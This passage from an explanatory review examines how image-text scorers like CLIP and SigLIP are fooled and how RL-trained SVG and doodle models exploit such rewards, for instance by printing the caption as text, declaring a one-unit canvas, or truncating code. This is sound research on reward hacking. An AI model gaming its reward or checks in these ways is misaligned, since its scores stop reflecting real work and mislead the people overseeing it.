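This halves the distance between the two averages. They chose the quarter to preserve as much of CLIP's accuracy as possible. The table gives the share of real photographs that each fooling image outscored.

| Search | Ordinary CLIP | Same image after the shift | New image made for the shifted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pixels | 99.92% | 3.2% | 63.2% |
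| Altered picture | 99.76% | 1.92% | 44.64% |
| Evolution | 97.92% | 1.28% | 38.64% |

The last column is the relevant one because a drawing program optimizes against whatever scorer it has. In that column, the pixel search still beat most of the photographs, so the shift does not fully solve the problem, as the second column of percentages might suggest. The evolved image lost the most, about 59 percentage points compared with 37 for random pixels. A restricted encoding may therefore give more protection once the scorer is harder to exploit, although each figure comes from a single image.

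They also retrained CLIP to match noise and fooling images to a special marker instead of a real label. The old fooling images then scored badly, but a new one scored about as well as real photographs. A separate detector recognized altered pictures with 99.01 per cent accuracy. They don't report making new pictures to evade it, as a search would if the detector became part of the score.

Later models have the same weakness. Fooling images made for BLIP and SigLIP clearly outscored real photographs. A version of CLIP with an older type of image network was somewhat harder to fool.

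### Scorers trained to resist small changes

Adversarial training is a more thorough way to repair a scorer. During training, a program keeps looking for small changes to each image that would mislead the network, and the network learns to ignore them. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, used a method called FARE. For each training image x, it minimizes

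max over δ of ‖ g_old(x) − g_new(x + δ) ‖²

where g_old is the original image network, g_new is the one in training, and δ is a change of at most 4 levels out of 255 in any colour value. The new network has to give the altered image the vector that the old one gave the clean image. The vectors stay compatible with CLIP's text network, so the result can replace CLIP in a drawing program.

They then ran the same search against both versions of CLIP, starting from noisy grey and changing the pixels freely to maximize similarity to a text. With ordinary CLIP, the search mainly produced noise. With the retrained version, it produced images with clearly recognizable features of their subjects, which included well-known paintings and public figures. The search used no primitive limit, compact encoding or augmentation, so the improvement came from the scorer.

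Croce and colleagues provide the cleanest comparison of scorers among these studies, because they kept the search and the encoding the same. They judged the images by eye and printed them beside their prompts, so their results don't show how many a person could name unaided. They also found that images reconstructed from another image's vector looked more realistic than images made from text, and they suspect the modality gap is the cause.

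The retrained networks agree with people more often in a related task. People had seen a reference image and two others, and chosen which of the two looked more like the reference. Ordinary CLIP made the same choice 87.2 per cent of the time and the FARE version 90.6 per cent. When Croce and colleagues altered the reference image to mislead the networks, agreement fell to zero for ordinary CLIP and to 74.3 per cent for the FARE version.

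Croce and colleagues report that robust scorers are less accurate on ordinary classification. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) tested robust CLIP models on naturally difficult images and found that they did worse than ordinary CLIP in most cases. Drawings are also unusual images, so a robust scorer may misjudge some good ones.

The training covers changes of 4 levels out of 255, but a black stroke on white paper changes a pixel by 255, so resistance to faint noise may not carry over to bold marks. Written words probably remain a problem. Reconstructions from robust models recovered small details such as text, which suggests that these networks still detect it. None of the studies here used a robust CLIP model to guide a program with a few strokes.

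### Legible images from larger encodings

Fort and Whitaker's layered encoding, which produced natural-looking pictures with ordinary CLIP models, is far larger than a plain image. If the layers include every size from 1 by 1 to 224 by 224, they contain about 11.3 million numbers, 75 times as many as a plain image of the full size.

The layers change which images the search reaches first. Each number in a coarse layer affects a large area, so a small adjustment can shift the whole composition, while fine static needs many coordinated changes in the finest layer. The finished images had about the same balance of coarse and fine detail as photographs. Fort and Whitaker report that the layers still needed random shifts and noise, much as CLIPDraw's curves needed augmentation.

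Coordinate networks have also produced recognizable pictures with CLIP. In *Implicit Inversion Turns CLIP into a Decoder*, D'Orazio, Briglia and colleagues (2026) adjusted the weights of a network that computes a colour from x and y, as a CPPN does, and produced scenes such as Prague castle and a bowl of oranges. Their network develops coarse forms before fine ones, and they start it from weights prepared with an adversarially robust model and correct for the mismatch between text and image vectors. Nguyen and colleagues used the same general kind of encoding without these safeguards and got patterns that people couldn't recognize. The search method and the scorer also differed, so the safeguards may not explain the whole difference, but it can't come from a tighter limit on the number of parameters.

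## Drawing models trained by reinforcement learning on image-text scores

CLIPDraw and the triangle program search for one picture at a time. Since 2025, several groups have instead trained language models to write drawings as code, using an automatic score of the rendered picture as the reward. The code is SVG (Scalable Vector Graphics), a text format that lists shapes, such as circles and curves, with their positions and colours. The models had already learned something about how people build pictures from shapes, because they were first trained on a lot of code that people wrote. This could keep their drawings legible even without a limit on the number of shapes.

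### How a reward trains the model

A language model writes code in tokens, short pieces of text that it picks one at a time. Gradients can't flow from the picture back through those picks, as they do through CLIPDraw's curves, so the model has to learn by trial and error. Three recent systems do this with a method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization). For each caption, the model writes a group of drawings, and a program renders them and gives each one a reward R. The advantage of drawing i is

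A_i = R_i − (average reward of the group)

Training makes the tokens in drawings with a positive advantage more likely, and the tokens in the others less likely.

An exploit can do more damage in a trained model than in a CLIPDraw search for a single picture, because the model can repeat the exploit for every caption. But GRPO can only reinforce what the model already writes occasionally, which should favour exploits that take a line of code over ones that need dozens of curves in exact positions.

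### SigLIP's score and no cap on shapes

*Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models* uses the simplest reward of the three:

reward = v · [ (s_text + 1) / 2 + λ (s_image + 1) / 2 ]

Here v is 1 if the answer has the required layout and its code renders, and 0 otherwise. The cosine s_text compares the drawing with the caption, and s_image compares the drawing with a reference picture if there is one. The main results use only the caption (λ = 0), with SigLIP as the scorer. Because a cosine of 0 becomes a reward of 0.5, any code that renders gets a much higher reward than code that doesn't, even if the picture has nothing to do with the caption.

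The model was Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open-weight language model. It trained on 95,026 captions of photographs and illustrations, without example drawings. Its drawings improved greatly on two tests that were not used in training. A question-answering model answered 59.6 per cent of questions about the drawings correctly, up from 32.5 per cent and slightly more than for drawings by Claude 3.7 Sonnet Thinking. On prompts that specify colours, positions and numbers of objects, Google's Gemini gave the drawings 60.8 out of 100, up from 8.8. Claude's drawings scored 84.8. SigLIP's quirks can't explain gains that large on tests scored by other models, but the paper reports no test with people.

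Nothing limited the number of shapes, and the number of SVG elements and the length of the code grew steadily during training. A motorcycle drawn early in training had four parts, and a later one had eight. The model also began adding details the caption didn't mention, such as sprinkles on a cake, and marked more and more of them "(optional)" in its comments.

The paper treats these extras as a gain in realism. They may also be an easy way to raise the score, since a scorer can respond to things that usually accompany the subject, as the classifiers did to the cellist in White's print. The counting results fit this second explanation. The counting score reached 60.0 at step 360 and fell to 51.4 by step 780, while the score for colouring objects correctly rose from 81.0 to 84.7. A cap on elements might have slowed the decline, but nobody tested one.

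The paper also estimates how strong a search this kind of training is, measured by how many drawings one would have to sample from an early version of the model, keeping only the best by SigLIP score, to match a later version. The estimate, extrapolated from smaller samples, is between a million and a hundred million. Training can therefore make drawings common that the original model would almost never produce, so finding few illegible drawings with high scores at the start is little reassurance.

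The paper describes two failures and a fix for each:

- **The caption as text.** SVG has an element that prints words, so the model can raise its score by printing the caption. The parser now sets v to 0 for any code that contains a text element. A limit on elements would not have helped, because one text element can hold a caption of any length.
- **Repetitive code.** In early experiments the model's choices became almost fixed, and it wrote degenerate code that repeated itself. GRPO stops encouraging an update once a token's probability has changed by a set proportion, which was 20 per cent in both directions. Raising the limit to 28 per cent for increases restored the variety. Nothing suggests that the repetitive drawings scored well, so this looks like a fault in the training procedure, not an exploit.

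The choice of scorer also affected the drawings. With CLIP as the reward, the model tended to use plain colour names such as "red" and "blue", while with SigLIP it used muted shades. The version trained on CLIP ViT-B/32 scored 54.5 per cent on question answering, five points below the SigLIP version. Both versions used the same starting model and encoding.

### A soft budget on code length

Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rendering-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Vector Graphics Generation*, went further and penalized long code. Their method, RLRF, mainly trains models to copy a given picture as SVG. The reward is a weighted sum of terms for pixel similarity, similarity according to DreamSim (which combines three vision networks, including CLIP) and code length. If the model's code has L tokens and the original file has L*, the length term is

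R_length = 1 − [ max(0, L − L*/2) / L* ]²

with a minimum of −1. The formula gives these values:

| Length compared with the original file | Length reward |
|---|---|
| Half or less | 1 |
| Equal | 0.75 |
| One and a half times | 0 |
| About 1.9 times or more | −1 |

This budget is soft, so the model can exceed it if the extra code improves the picture enough to offset the penalty. The budget also adjusts to the subject, since an intricate picture usually has a longer original file.

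Before RLRF, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had learned from 1.7 million pictures paired with their SVG files. On a hard test set, its code averaged about 2,800 tokens longer than the original files. After RLRF, the excess fell to about 250 tokens, and the pixel error fell from 8.60 to 4.01.

It isn't clear how much of the reduction in code length came from the length term. Rodriguez and colleagues compared seven sets of rewards, two of which included the term, but no two sets differed only in that term, and the comparison reports picture quality, not code length. Other factors may also have shortened the code. The earlier model occasionally got stuck repeating commands until it ran out of room, which a reward for good pictures would discourage anyway. Training also imposed a hard cap on length, set for each batch just above the length of its longest original file.

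In some runs, the model also exploited the length term by writing shorter and shorter code until the output was unusable. Rodriguez and colleagues attribute this to the length reward continuing to favour shorter code. As printed, however, the formula gives the same reward for any code below half the original length, so it neither rewards further shortening nor prevents it. The researchers tried a fixed penalty of −1 below that point, but it worked better to start the length term at a weight of 0.1 and raise it gradually once the model had learned to draw accurately.

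The model also learned to exploit the canvas size. An SVG file specifies its own dimensions, and the program originally used them to set the rendering size. The model declared a canvas of one unit by one unit, so the program shrank both the drawing and the original picture to almost nothing, which made them look much alike. Rendering at the original picture's size solved the problem.

Neither exploit needed many shapes, and a stroke budget would have stopped neither. Both came from details of the reward and the file format.

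One RLRF experiment shows that learning from human-made graphics helped a great deal, even though the reward and the set of available shapes stayed the same. Applying RLRF to the same Qwen model gave a pixel error of 14.23 without first training it on the 1.7 million human-made examples, and 4.42 with that training. Training on the examples alone gave 8.60.

Those examples determine where the model starts, but reinforcement learning can then move it away. GRPO often includes a penalty for drifting from the original model. Rodriguez and colleagues tried the penalty and dropped it because the reward rose faster without it, and the symbolic graphics work also trained without one. But a faster rise in reward is an improvement only if the reward is hard to exploit.

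### When the prompt is a caption

For drawing from a caption, Rodriguez and colleagues trained another model, Qwen3-8B, on about 16,000 captions. This task had no original files to measure the code against, so the length formula can't be applied. The soft budget was therefore never used with an image-text score, the kind of reward a stroke budget is meant to protect.

Here too the model learned to print the prompt with a text element. The program now removes text elements before rendering, so printing the prompt no longer increases the reward. Rodriguez and colleagues also added a vision-language model to the reward as a judge, to reduce reliance on CLIP. They also report that CLIP rewards were ineffective because flat shapes look so unlike the photographs CLIP was trained on. The symbolic graphics work improved clearly with CLIP rewards, so the problem may be specific to Rodriguez and colleagues'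 setup.

The judge, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, answered questions such as "Does the drawing resemble the description". The results depend on who does the checking:

| Test captions | CLIP score × 100, before and after | Larger Qwen judge, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 22.50 → 24.42 | 2.74 → 3.65 |
| Icons | 30.09 → 30.20 | 3.77 → 3.88 |
| Illustrations | 29.05 → 29.06 | 3.63 → 3.95 |

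These figures are for the version trained on photograph captions. On illustrations, the Qwen judge's scores clearly improved, but the CLIP scores did not. Rodriguez and colleagues consider CLIP a poor judge of such drawings, and say they tuned the larger judge's instructions to match human preferences. But the two Qwen models are closely related, so part of the gain could come from biases they share. Rodriguez and colleagues don't report human ratings, which would help settle this.

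### Drawings that people rated

Xing, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Reason-SVG*, did ask people. Their model writes a plan in six stages, from a rough concept to the final assembly, and then the SVG code. It first learned from examples that included 10,000 drawings with written plans, and then from this reward:

reward = 0.1 · plan + 0.1 · renders + 0.6 · CLIP + 0.2 · HPSv2

The plan term checks only for the markers that should separate the stages, so an empty plan with the right markers would pass. HPSv2 is a version of CLIP trained to predict which images people prefer.

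Reinforcement learning raised the average CLIP score from 0.310 to 0.345 and HPSv2 from 19.50 to 21.80. Since both models supplied the reward, these increases show only that training raised the scores it was designed to raise. Human ratings are better evidence that the drawings improved. Nineteen people with a background in design rated drawings for 50 prompts without knowing which system had made them. On a scale of 1 to 5, accuracy of meaning rose from 3.95 before reinforcement learning to 4.53 after it, and visual appeal rose from 3.70 to 4.42.

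So training on an image-text score can produce drawings that people rate higher, at least with this starting model and this mix of rewards. The raters judged each drawing against its prompt, which is easier than identifying the subject without the prompt. A drawing with the subject's name written on it might also have done well. Xing and colleagues describe no exploits and no rule against text elements when they present the reward and the results.

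They set no penalty for length either, so the ratings improved without any pressure towards brevity. The average output grew from about 1,500 to 3,200 tokens during reinforcement learning, though these counts probably include the written plan. They note that longer, more structured answers tended to receive higher rewards. Unlike the other two systems, this one kept a small penalty for drifting from the original model, but there is no run without it for comparison, so its effect is unknown.

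### Owls from a network that learned from doodles

A student project at Stanford in 2026 began with SketchRNN, a network that already drew much like a person. It produces a drawing as a series of pen movements, which it learned from *Quick, Draw!*, a collection of 50 million human doodles. The students further trained a version that draws owls, using a CLIP reward. The reward was the probability that CLIP assigned to "a sketch of an owl" over a cat, a dog, a bird and a fish, rather than the raw CLIP score. In one variant of the training, the program also scored the unfinished drawing after every 25 pen movements, up to 250, and added up the results.

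They then generated 2,000 owls with each version and showed them to a separate classifier trained on the doodles:

| Further training | CLIP's probability for "owl" | Classified as owls |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.478 | 97.7% |
| CLIP reward for the finished drawing | 0.585 | 99.1% |
| CLIP reward along the way | 0.644 | 96.4% |
| Pixel similarity to one owl | 0.284 | 86.0% |

The project's headline gain of 35 per cent is the rise from 0.478 to 0.644. If the reward used CLIP's usual multiplier of 100, this required the owl caption's raw score to rise by only about 0.007 relative to the other captions.

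The classifier's 96.4 per cent is not enough to prove the students' conclusion that the network had not gamed CLIP. The classifier already recognized 97.7 per cent of the owls before the CLIP training, so it had almost no room to register an improvement, and its figure fell slightly. The result does show that the drawings remained recognizable as owls to a doodle classifier. But because the classifier chose among the same five animals as the reward, it could also miss a drawing that had become less like a fish without becoming more like an owl.

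The main result may not be stable. In a separate comparison, the students varied the weight given to early checkpoints. Weighting all checkpoints equally, as in the main experiment, produced a CLIP probability of only 0.389, and the classifier recognized 76.8 per cent of the owls. Both figures are worse than with no further training. Versions that gave early checkpoints less weight reached probabilities of 0.66 to 0.70, and the classifier recognized between 97.8 and 99.4 per cent of their owls. These results are better evidence against exploitation than the main result, though the recognition rates were still close to the maximum. Training also lasted only 312 updates, which may be too few for an exploit to develop.

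A model trained on human strokes can still draw words. In *SketchFlow*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a network on all 345 categories of *Quick, Draw!* to turn CLIP vectors into pen strokes, without reinforcement learning. For some captions outside those categories, it drew strokes resembling the prompt word instead of the object. They attribute such failures to an imprecise match between CLIP's text vectors and its vectors for sketches. Since no reward encouraged the words, the tendency must come from CLIP's vectors or from the doodles. A rule against text elements would not catch these words, because the letters are drawn as strokes.

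Zhou and colleagues also suspect that clutter can inflate CLIP scores, which would be a reason to limit strokes. Their figures fit this suspicion for chairs but not for buses. Chairs by NeuralSVG, a program that optimizes shapes with the help of an image generator, scored 0.304 and took about 226 points to describe, even after simplification. Human drawings of chairs scored 0.283 with about 29 points. NeuralSVG's buses used three times as many points as the human drawings but scored only 0.224, compared with 0.284 for the human ones.

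### The same training with pixels

*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* applies this kind of training to Janus-Pro, an image generator that produces pixels instead of shapes. The study trained it on HPSv2, on an object detector, on a model that judges whether an image matches its prompt, and on HPSv2 and the detector together.

Each reward mostly improved the scores closest to it, while others stalled or fell. *Reason-SVG* shows a similar pattern. When Xing and colleagues removed CLIP from the reward, the CLIP score fell from 0.310 before reinforcement learning to 0.289 after it. When they removed HPSv2, the HPSv2 score also fell below its starting value, to 18.25. A model that draws vector graphics can evidently still improve on one measure at the expense of another.

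The visible failures differed from those in SVG. Training on HPSv2 alone made the colours garish, and its scores began to collapse after about 1,200 steps. The detector and the matching model gave higher scores to plain scenes with the object in the middle. Every reward, including the combination, produced distortions such as bent tennis rackets, people with extra limbs and a human body with a bear's head.

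The SVG exploits were specific tricks that the researchers could block with a line or two of code once they had noticed them. Errors such as badly drawn hands are harder to block because no simple rule can detect them. Vector drawings can also have extra limbs, since another leg takes only one more shape, and the falling counting scores suggest that image-text rewards do little to discourage this. The SVG papers don't measure such errors separately, so it is unclear whether simple shapes make them rarer.

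For the pixel generator, the researchers collected 202 pairs of images, each with one image that had visible defects and one that had none. HPSv2 scored the defect-free image higher in only 53 per cent of pairs, about the same as guessing. They then refined a vision-language model's instructions for spotting defects, and it chose correctly in 80 per cent. Adding this detector to the HPSv2 reward raised realism, as judged by GPT-4o, from 0.45 to 0.58, while the score for visual appeal fell from 0.61 to 0.55. A model trained against the detector for long enough might learn to exploit its remaining mistakes as well.
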